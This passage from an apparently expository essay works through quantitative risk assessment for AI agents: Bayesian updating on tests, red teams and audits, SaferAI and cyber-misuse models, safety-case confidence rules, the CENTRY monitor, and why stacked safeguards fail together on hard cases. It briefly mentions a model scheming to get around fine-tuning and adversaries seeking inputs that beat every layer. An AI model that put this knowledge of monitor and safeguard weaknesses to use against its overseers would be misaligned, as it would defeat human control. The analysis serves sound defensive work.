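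In a simplified example of this effect, the attempt rate is fixed at 1 in 1,000. The filter's miss rate is either 2% or 18% and the reviewer's is either 10% or 30%, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%. The retailer then completes 100,000 tasks, with about 100 attempts among them, and finds no losses.

| Filter misses | Reviewer misses | Expected losses | Probability of no losses | Posterior |
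|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 82% | 53% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6 | 55% | 36% |
| 18% | 10% | 1.8 | 17% | 11% |
| 18% | 30% | 5.4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The probability that the filter is poor is now 11%. If the retailer then learns that the reviewer is the careless one, who misses 30%, this probability drops below 1%, because a poor filter and a careless reviewer would almost certainly have let some losses through. Multiplying the two posterior means gives 0.65% as the share of attempts that pass both barriers, but the correct figure is 0.53%.

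Simulation handles this dependence easily. The retailer can draw many sets of three rates from the posteriors in its test table, calculate the harm rate h for each set, and weight the set by (1 − h)^100,000, the probability of no losses in 100,000 tasks. Weighting lowers the mean harm rate from 6.0 to about 4 in a million. It also makes this a Bayesian update, unlike the simulation in CORTEX.

The layers can remain independent even when all the data come from the same tasks. If the retailer records how many attempts occurred, how many passed the filter and how many passed the reviewer, the likelihood again splits into three parts. A log of every stage is therefore more useful than a count of losses.

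### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses the same building blocks to estimate how much harm people could do with AI's help. Its method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the steps an attempt must complete, and the damage if it succeeds.
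3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, mainly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total risk.

The steps of an attack form a Bayesian network with AND, OR and CHOICE gates. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, and the modellers fit a Beta distribution to each probability. For unbounded quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution rescaled to the range from a to b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess.

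A single Monte Carlo loop then combines the estimates. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. Using one expert per run preserves differences in outlook. If one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 30% each, the average chance that both steps occur is 5%, the mean of 1% and 9%. Mixing the experts' answers within a run would give 20% × 20%, or 4%.

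SaferAI presents the method as a way to state the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum. However, the loop represents only uncertainty about the quantities, so it produces a distribution of expected annual damage that leaves out chance variation from year to year. For rare and very costly attacks, this distribution can differ greatly from the distribution of actual annual damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists a second, inner loop for chance outcomes as a possible extension.

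The modellers set the leak to zero for simplicity, which biases the estimate downwards because, as they acknowledge, they have not included every route to success. The formula printed for the AND gate also needs correcting before reuse. It omits the factor for any step that did not occur, so it gives an attack in which no step occurred a success probability of 1. The path calculation later in the paper uses the ordinary product and does not have this problem.

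### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur redirecting invoices by phishing to a state agency stealing weapons designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power networks. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics.

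Because such models multiply the probabilities of successive steps, small changes at each step can greatly change the result. For ransomware against small companies, the baseline rates include 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for moving between machines, 80% for deploying the ransomware and about 30% for getting paid. These six rates alone multiply to about 3.3%. If AI raised each rate by a tenth of its value, the product would rise by 77%.

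The rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the previous step. They argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any step fails, but that does not follow. Suppose steps one and three both require a skill that half of attackers have, and step two succeeds half the time for everyone. The attack succeeds 25% of the time, but conditioning only on the previous step gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The shortcut works when reaching a step implies success at all the earlier ones. The refund reviewer, for example, sees only payments that passed the filter. The experts also estimate each step for a stated level of AI capability, which accounts for some of the remaining dependence.

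The capability levels come from two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for. The researchers compared a world without useful AI to one with the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and to one with a hypothetical system that solves every task in both.

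In seven of the nine scenarios, the 2025 systems raised expected annual damage above the baseline, most of all for amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised it further. The main contributor varied by scenario: AI added attackers in some, and raised the success rate or the damage per attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

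Murray and colleagues divide the increase among factors by taking the logarithm of each factor's change, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. The retailer can do the same with its estimate. Testing multiplied the attempt rate by 0.83, the filter's miss rate by 0.43 and the reviewer's miss rate by 0.83, so the filter test accounts for 70% of the fall from 20 to 6.0 losses in a million, measured on the logarithmic scale.

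In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, access to 2025 systems appeared to reduce the damage. Part of the explanation offered is that unreliable AI tools could slow down skilled attackers. The rest seems to be an artefact of the fitted distributions. The baseline ranges were wide and skewed, while the estimates with AI often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges. With a best guess of 10, a PERT distribution has a mean of 23.5 if the range is 1 to 100, but 10.8 if the range is 5 to 20. Expected damage can therefore fall by half just because an estimator expressed more confidence.

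Only the model for ransomware against small companies uses estimates from human experts, of whom there were nine. The other eight models use estimates from a language model simulating experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, both of which raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

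### Where judgement would give way to data

Apart from the historical figures behind the baseline, the SaferAI calculation propagates expert judgement throughout. Entering a new benchmark score only selects the expert estimates for that level of capability. In a Bayesian network this counts as conditioning on evidence, but the experts alone supply the relationship between the score and an attack's success, and no result in the model can correct it.

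The fitted Beta distributions would be easy to update if suitable data existed. Suppose an expert's belief about the probability that an attacker gets into a network is Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 60%, and defenders then record 20 comparable attempts, of which 9 succeed. The posterior is Beta(15, 15), with a mean of 50%. Such records are hard to find because attackers mostly reveal their successes and victims can report only the attacks they detect, so the number of failed attempts is usually unknown.

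Data on total damage would work like the retailer's count of final losses. If a model predicted a tenfold increase and none appeared, at least one factor must be wrong, but the data would not show which. SaferAI therefore hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI and could test individual steps.

So far, the checks mostly concern the elicitation process. In one, the SaferAI team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot implausible values, not that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

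### Two other ways to divide the risk

Wisakanto and colleagues, who prefer orders of magnitude to precise probabilities, divide the risk into fewer parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes their formula as multiplying the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that misuse leads to harm. Assessors go through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world to look for hazards, then place each scenario in bands for likelihood and severity.

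For the refund agent, the bands might be 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for the attempt rate, 1% to 10% for the filter's miss rate, and 10% to 100% for the reviewer's. Multiplying the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a range from 0.1 to 100 losses in a million. If we instead treat the three rates as independent and spread each evenly over its band on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the probability lies between about 0.3 and 29 in a million. The wider range has the advantage of holding even if the assessor has been too optimistic about all three layers for the same reason.

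Wisakanto and colleagues have built the framework into a workbook that combines the assessor's entries into a risk report card. The workbook makes the procedure practical and its assumptions visible. Testing whether the bands contain the true frequencies of harm would still require outcome data.

A third decomposition concentrates on human oversight. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

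P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and S is the size of the loss. For the refund agent, the failure probability is the attempt rate of 1 in 1,000. The probability that a failure leads to harm is 10% × 20%, or 2%. If the average wrongful payment is $200, the expected loss is $4,000 per million tasks with the reviewer and $20,000 without.

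This separation is useful because model developers mostly control how often the system fails, while the organisation using it controls how many failures take effect. It depends on the failure rate staying the same when the level of automation changes. That may not hold if, for example, a retailer tests an agent more carefully before removing the reviewer.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with an invented lender and one real incident. The lender makes 1,000 credit decisions a month. The system fails in 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. They assume that 85% of failures cause harm under full automation and 15% with human review, so review reduces the expected monthly loss from $1.275 million to $225,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes the benefit of review.

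The real incident is the 2012 collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. The paper sets the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and the probability that a failure caused harm at 0.9, then solves for a failure probability of about 0.98. However, the formula gives an average over many possible outcomes, and $440 million is a single outcome that was chosen because it was a disaster. The calculation therefore cannot show how often such updates fail. The 0.9 is also the automation level the paper assigned to the firm, reused as a probability.

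Their conclusion that Knight should have moved resources from testing to oversight does not follow from these figures either. In their scenarios, stronger oversight reduces the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Oversight could still be the better investment if it were much cheaper, but they do not compare the costs.

Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to future work. They estimate that detecting a threefold difference in the rate of harm with reasonable confidence would take more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. To separate how often a system fails from how often its failures get through, researchers would also need either pre-deployment tests with known error rates or records of failures that someone caught in time.

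## Layers as evidence: updating on several assessments

An assessment changes what the retailer should believe about the agent, whereas a barrier reduces the number of failures that cause harm. Several assessments may support different conclusions, and Bayes' rule can combine their findings into one probability. The calculation is simplest in odds.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Let F mean that the refund agent has a serious flaw, S that it is sound, and E some finding, such as a failed audit. Bayes' rule gives two equations:

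P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E)

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(E):

P(F | E) / P(S | E) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | S)]

The posterior odds of a flaw, on the left, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the agent is flawed divided by its probability if the agent is sound. The auditors in the first section flagged 80% of flawed agents and 20% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 4. A flag therefore moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, which matches what we found by counting agents.

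With two findings, the numerator of the likelihood ratio becomes P(E₁ | F) × P(E₂ | E₁, F). If the findings are conditionally independent given the agent's condition, the second factor is P(E₂ | F), and the denominator simplifies in the same way. The combined ratio is then the product of the two separate ratios, and each further finding that is also conditionally independent multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

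### A benchmark, a red team and an audit

Suppose 10% of agents of this type have a serious flaw, and the retailer commissions three assessments. The audit is lighter than the one in the first section.

| Assessment | Flawed agent passes | Sound agent passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 6 |
| Red team | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 5 |
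| Audit | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 7 |

If the agent passes all three assessments, the ratios multiply to 0.082. The odds of a flaw fall from 1:9 to about 1:109, a probability of 0.9%. Counting agents gives the same result. Among 1,000 such agents, 100 are flawed, and 6 of those pass all three (100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). About 656 of the 900 sound agents also pass, so 6 of the roughly 662 that pass are flawed, or 0.9%.

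| Findings | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 0.082 | 0.9% |
| Only the red team fails the agent | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Only the benchmark fails the agent | 1.1 | 11% |
| Only the audit fails the agent | 1.7 | 16% |
| Only the audit passes the agent | 10 | 53% |
| Three failures | 210 | 96% |

If an agent fails the benchmark but passes the other two assessments, the retailer's estimate barely changes, because the failure multiplies the odds that the agent is flawed by 6 and the two passes together divide them by 5.4. A failure carries more weight than a pass here because sound agents rarely fail any one assessment, whereas flawed agents often pass. Even so, a retailer that rejected every agent that failed at least one of the three assessments would turn away 27% of sound agents.

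As with the planted payments, the results only need to be independent once the agent's condition is known. Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong result if the assessments repeat one another, for example by using the same attack prompts.

To turn the probability of a flaw into expected losses, the retailer needs to know how much a flaw raises the rate of attempted unauthorised payments. Suppose a flawed agent attempts one in 1 of every 200 tasks and a sound agent in 1 of every 1,800, which averages out at the 1 in 1,000 used earlier. If the filter still misses 10% and the reviewer 20%, whether or not the agent is flawed, three passes lower the expected losses from 20 to 12 per million tasks. Multiplying 20 by the three pass rates, as if the assessments were barriers, would wrongly give 1.2. Further passes could not lower the expected losses below 11 per million tasks, because that is the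 loss rate of a sound agent.

The pass rates in the table also need evidence. Most assessors know roughly how often systems pass their tests, but not how often flawed systems do. The retailer could plant known flaws in copies of the agent and send them to the auditors. If 6 of 20 flawed copies passed, a uniform prior would give the pass rate a 95% credible interval of about 15% to 52%. The probability of a flaw after three passes would then be between 0.5% and 1.6%, even with the other rates known exactly. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones.

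### When averaging is the better rule

An organisation that averages three risk estimates misses the combined effect of separate pieces of evidence that point the same way, because an average always falls between the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose each assessor starts from the same 10%, sees only a pass on their own assessment and reports a probability. The benchmark team reports 4.7%, the red team 5.8% and the auditors 3.6%. Their average is 4.7%, about five times the correct 0.9%.

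With equal weights and a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the assessors' odds, which here gives 4.6%. Each assessor's odds are the shared prior odds times one likelihood ratio, so the pool contains the prior odds once but only the cube root of the combined ratio, which in effect counts each assessment as a third of an assessment. To recover the right answer from the three reports, the retailer should multiply their odds and divide twice by the prior odds, because the product includes the prior three times instead of once.

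When the agent fails only the benchmark, the reports are 40%, 5.8% and 3.6%. Their arithmetic average is 16% and their geometric pool is 10%, while the correct probability is 11%. The geometric pool comes close only because it uses the cube root of the combined likelihood ratio, and that ratio is already near 1 here.

Pooling is reasonable when people have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. Suppose three analysts, again with a 10% prior, read one audit report and put the probability of a flaw at 2%, 4% and 6%. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the report three times and give 0.4%. The arithmetic average is 4.0% and the geometric pool is 3.6%, both sensible summaries of the analysts' disagreement.

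The two kinds of pool can differ widely when estimates are far apart. For estimates of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic average is 25.5% and the geometric pool is 9.1%. A single estimate of zero forces the geometric pool to zero, so one overconfident analyst can override everyone else.

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a critical review of pooling rules, discusses external Bayesianity, which means that a group reaches the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the agent fails the audit, with a likelihood ratio of 7, after the two analysts have given their 1% and 50%. Averaging first and then updating gives 71%, while updating each analyst first gives 47%. The geometric pool gives 41% either way, which is a good reason to prefer it when the group expects more shared evidence. When there are several possible outcomes,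 arithmetic averaging has the advantage that the group gets the same probability for a broad category whether it merges the narrower categories before or after averaging.

Real assessors usually fall between the two cases, with some evidence in common and some of their own. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, treats each expert's estimate as the true value plus an error, and allows the errors to be correlated across experts. Equally reliable experts each add the same amount of information if their errors are independent, but a second expert adds almost nothing as the correlation approaches 1. The decision maker therefore has to judge both how accurate each expert is and how much the experts' sources overlap.

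### Passing confidence up a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to build one. Each claim rests on subclaims or directly on evidence. The subclaims should together imply the claim above them, and a "side-claim" states any condition needed for that inference to hold. The builders also search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them.

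Their test for evidence uses the same comparison as the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. One measure they recommend divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum, so evidence that is equally likely either way scores zero. For the claim that the refund agent is sound, a pass on the audit scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5, and a pass from the red team scores 0.29.

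Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a test's result is correct. Its developers validated it on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed. The earlier success is no evidence of how well the oracle handles the new requirements, so without further information it has zero weight. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against assigning numbers and suggest answering the same questions with grades such as low, medium and high.

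Later versions of the method do include numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies them to part of a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model. The claim is that, if a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case in time, and the developer then takes the model offline within a day. A side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay.

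There are two rules for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims and side-claims. The product rule multiplies their probabilities, assuming they are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues give the three subclaims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If the side-claims are certain, the product rule gives a confidence of 43%. The doubts are 40%, 10% and 20%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 30%.

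Sum of doubts is the more cautious rule because it gives a lower limit that holds however the claims depend on one another. The sum is exact only when no two doubts can be true together, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact when the doubts are independent. Independent doubts can be true together, so the sum counts some cases twice and gives 30% instead of 43%.

When doubts are small, the two rules give nearly the same result. This part of the argument has seven components, including side-claims, and under either rule each needs a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. With 100 components, each would need 99.95%, and at 99.3% each the product would be only about 50%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can be that confident about claims concerning the future, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day.

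The result depends on an argument in which every component must hold. If two independent arguments each gave 80% confidence in a claim, and either would be enough, the combined confidence would be 96%. Barrett and colleagues suggest diverse arguments of this kind as one solution, but it is difficult to find arguments that don't share a weak assumption.

Low confidence in an argument also doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. If monitoring takes two days but the remaining steps are quick, the developer still meets the seven-day deadline, even though one subclaim has failed. Because the subclaims together imply the claim but aren't all necessary for it, the product is a lower limit on the claim's probability, although Barrett and colleagues' equation treats the two as equal. The 43% measures the strength of the argument, and a regulator who reads it as the chance of meeting the deadline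 would be too pessimistic.

Developers can sometimes make a claim easier to support by including a probability in it. The claim "The agent will never make an unauthorised payment" is almost impossible to support. The tests in the previous section give a posterior probability of about 97% that the loss rate is below 20 per million tasks, if the test payments resemble real ones and the model is right. If the retailer is 95% confident that both assumptions hold, the probability that the loss rate is below 20 per million is at least about 92%.

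### Where the starting probabilities come from

Applying the rules requires a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument. For claims about the future, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing a panel of human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the group's answers and gave a new probability. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

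On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts (they matched the observed frequencies more closely), even though the human forecasters had more recent information. This test used actual outcomes, but it covered general news questions, not claims about AI safeguards, and one selected set of 100 questions is small for judging calibration.

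The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters from the cyber safety case was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth defeater, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), got 19%. The procedure was reproducible, with ten repetitions giving nearly the same figures (standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points). But copies of one model share its training data and its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. It is therefore appropriate to average their answers, as with three analysts who read one report, and it would be a serious error to multiply them as if they were 50 separate findings.

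### Objections to quantified confidence

According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that proponents usually demonstrated a method on an example rather than testing it in an experiment or against historical cases. They also found that the methods could give implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before being used to approve a critical system.

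Averaging the confidence in subclaims can give a misleading result. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, each that a particular hazard is under control. If nine have 99% confidence and the tenth has zero, the average is 89%, although the claim that all ten hazards are under control is certainly false. The product rule correctly gives zero, but the product rises to 91% if the developer leaves the tenth hazard out of the argument. The side-claim that the list of hazards is complete should prevent this, provided that confidence in it falls when a hazard is missing.

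Practitioners share the scepticism. In 19 interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 people viewed quantitative methods negatively, 5 had no clear opinion and 1 was positive. Some doubted that a single number could represent a qualitative judgement. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them. These interviews don't establish which methods are accurate, but a figure that assessors don't believe is unlikely to influence a deployment decision.

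The designers of Assurance 2.0 reply that their method escapes these problems because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument valid and sound, and because their rules are conservative. This deals with some of the implausible results, since a reviewer should notice a hazard with zero confidence before anyone calculates an average. But neither safeguard makes the starting probabilities more accurate, and according to Barrett and colleagues, the designers themselves attach little significance to the absolute figures. They recommend using the figures to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help, which is a much weaker use than approving a system because its confidence exceeds 95%.

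### Subjective logic

A single probability can hide how much evidence lies behind it. An assessor with no information and one with a thousand balanced results may both say 50%. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, address this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. With r pieces of favourable evidence and s unfavourable ones, they are

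belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

where W is the weight of the prior. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability before any evidence.

For a success rate, this is the Beta calculation from the first section in different notation. The filter caught 49 planted payments and missed 1, and the team's prior was worth 20 trials with a 90% catch rate. Setting W to 20 and the base rate to 0.9 gives a belief of 0.70, a disbelief of 0.014 and an uncertainty of 0.286. Adding the belief to the uncertainty times the base rate gives an expected catch rate of 95.7%, which matches the posterior mean miss rate of 4.3%. With the common default of W = 2, uncertainty would be only 0.038, so it depends on the weight chosen for the prior as well as on the data.

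Herd and colleagues assign an operation to every link in a safety argument. Where a claim rests on evidence, the assessor gives one opinion of the claim assuming the evidence holds and another assuming it doesn't. To use ordinary probabilities, if the retailer is 90% sure that its planted payments resemble real ones, it might think the filter is 95% likely to be adequate if they do and 50% likely if they don't. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%. Multiplying 90% by 95% would give only 85.5%, because it leaves out the chance that the filter is adequate even though the planted payments don't resemble real ones.

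Cumulative fusion combines several sources on one claim when they have no evidence in common, and averaging fusion combines them when they depend on the same evidence. Cumulative fusion adds the sources' evidence counts, which lowers uncertainty, while averaging fusion avoids counting a repeated source twice. Choosing between them resembles choosing between multiplication and pooling, but the results can be very different for a claim that is simply true or false.

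Suppose two independent assessors each report 8 pieces of evidence for a claim and 2 against, with W = 2 and a base rate of 50%. Each assessor's expected probability for the claim is 75%, and cumulative fusion, which adds their counts, gives 77%. If each assessor had instead moved from even odds to 75% because of a separate finding, both likelihood ratios would be 3 and the combined probability would be 90%. Adding counts is right for estimating how often a filter works, but it is too cautious for deciding whether an agent has a particular flaw, because two independent findings can make the answer nearly certain. A clean audit also doesn't come with a count, so someone must decide how many successes it should count as.

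The approach shows dependence and missing evidence more clearly than a single probability does. Herd and colleagues illustrate it with a simple example assessment, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient.

### CENTRY and evidence from a running system

After a one-time audit, a deployed system keeps producing new evidence with every interaction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that continually updates its estimates of the risk from a system's data, hardware and model. The monitor uses only the system's inputs and outputs, and represents each source of risk by a hidden variable with a bell-shaped distribution. A fourth hidden variable describes short-term behaviour, so that the monitor can try to distinguish temporary anomalies from lasting problems.

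In each cycle, CENTRY predicts the next interaction, observes what happens and measures how surprising it was. It then updates the hidden variables, rates the three sources of risk and chooses an intervention, such as blocking an unreliable data source. It also adjusts its own model and uses the updated beliefs as the next prior. Unlike the simulation in CORTEX, this design includes a likelihood, which specifies how probable each interaction is under different hidden states. The exact posterior would be hard to calculate, so CENTRY approximates it with a bell curve that explains the interaction well while staying close to the prior.

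In the worked example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about combining two medicines. The assistant confidently replies that no special monitoring is needed and gives no source. CENTRY had assigned this type of answer a probability of 4%. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 3.22, which is above the alert threshold of 2.5.

Banerjee and Raju point out that surprise alone is a poor measure of risk, since harmless answers can be unusual and harmful ones routine. The likelihood ratio determines how much an answer should change the odds of a data problem. If a bad data source would produce such answers 40% of the time and a good one 4%, the answer multiplies those odds by 10. If both would produce them 4% of the time, the odds stay the same, even though the answer is just as surprising.

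In the example, the hidden data variable then has a posterior with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its rating is the probability that the variable is above zero. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the rating is 0.977. The hardware and model ratings are 0.011 and 0.036. Because the data rating exceeds 0.90, CENTRY blocks the low-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer.

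The rating of 0.98 is the model's probability that a hidden variable lies above a chosen point. It is not a 98% probability of harm, and it does not measure how far above that point the variable lies. A mean of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.025 would produce the same rating as a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. To relate the rating to actual harm, a user would need data on how often systems with that rating cause harm.

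Banerjee and Raju chose the example's posterior rather than calculating it from interactions. They also assumed how the intervention would change the data variable. Under that assumption, its mean falls to −0.40 and its rating to 0.02, so the improvement illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence that the intervention works.

Attributing a problem to one source is harder than the example suggests. A wrong answer may come from bad data or a bad model, and evidence that the data is good makes a bad model more likely, and vice versa. The retailer had the same difficulty when it counted only final losses and could not tell the filter's faults from the reviewer's. CENTRY's formula for the next prior multiplies the separate distributions of the hidden variables, which discards the dependence between them at every cycle.

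The paper proves many guarantees, each under stated assumptions. One gives a minimum probability that all three risks stay within their limits for a set number of steps. It works like the sum of doubts. The user divides an allowed failure probability among every source and step, and the monitor must keep the predicted probability of each violation within its share. If 5% is split equally over ten steps and three sources, each share is about 0.17%, which must also cover any error in the predicted probability. Checking the accuracy of those predictions would take many observations of the true risks, which CENTRY treats as hidden.

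Banerjee and Raju say they have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. They propose several tests, including one that degrades a system's data while leaving its hardware and model alone. The data rating should then rise while the other two stay roughly constant. For the refund agent, the retailer could corrupt some order records in a test copy and see whether the monitor's data rating or its model rating rises.

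## When layers are not independent

Corrupted order records could mislead the agent, and if the filter and the reviewer check a payment against the same false record, they may both let it through. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single condition that makes several layers fail together, which can remove most of the protection that several safeguards seem to offer.

### The argument for stacking safeguards

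Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards in case some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with a simple calculation. One safety technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failure would all fail together with probability 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. The argument has four premises:

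1. Any one technique is enough to prevent the disaster, so it happens only if all ten fail at once.
2. Each technique, used alone, fails with a probability of 10%.
3. Using the techniques together does not make any of them less reliable.
4. Learning that some of the techniques have failed does not change the probability that the others fail.

A developer can test each technique alone, then test it again with the others in place, because a reviewer who trusts the filter, for example, may check less carefully. But separate failure rates provide no evidence for the fourth premise, that the techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that if the ten techniques always failed together, the chance of disaster would still be 10%, a billion times the original answer, even though the other three premises are true.

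Dependence can enter a layered assessment in several ways:

- Failures can be dependent. The payments that the filter misses may be the ones that the reviewer also tends to miss, so more losses occur than the separate miss rates suggest.
- The errors of assessments can be dependent. A benchmark and an audit may both pass a flawed agent because they use the same test prompts. This does not change how often the agent causes harm, but it makes the two passes weaker evidence of safety.
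- Uncertain parameters can be dependent. If two filters come from one supplier, bad news about one should make the retailer more pessimistic about the other.

### Why hard cases make layers fail together

In the original example, the reviewer missed 20% of the harmful payments that had passed the filter. Suppose the retailer had instead measured the 20% on a random sample of all harmful payments. Suppose also that one attempt in ten is hard to detect, perhaps because it comes with a convincing story, and that the filter and reviewer miss payments independently within the hard group and within the rest.

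| Type of attempt | Share of attempts | Filter misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| Other | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates gives 2%, but 4.25% of attempts get past both layers, so the retailer should expect 42.5 losses per million tasks instead of 20. The filter changes the mix of payments that the reviewer sees. Of the payments that get past the filter, 55% are hard, which raises the reviewer's miss rate on that whole group to 42.5%. If we record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, the correlation between the two layers is only 0.19, so even a weak correlation can more than double the number of losses. An adversary who can choose what to attempt will seek out the hard cases.

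Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general result for programs written by separate teams. Engineers had hoped that running several such programs side by side would make software as dependable as duplicated hardware. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². For an input chosen at random, we take the average over x, written E:

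P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent, and Var(θ) is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. When difficulty varies, the programs' failures are therefore not independent, even if the teams work independently. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

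Failures can be dependent even when the average failure rate is low. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and a few cause many. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%. Assuming independence and squaring 0.58% would give 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low.

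The filter and the reviewer are different kinds of layer, so they need separate difficulty functions. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

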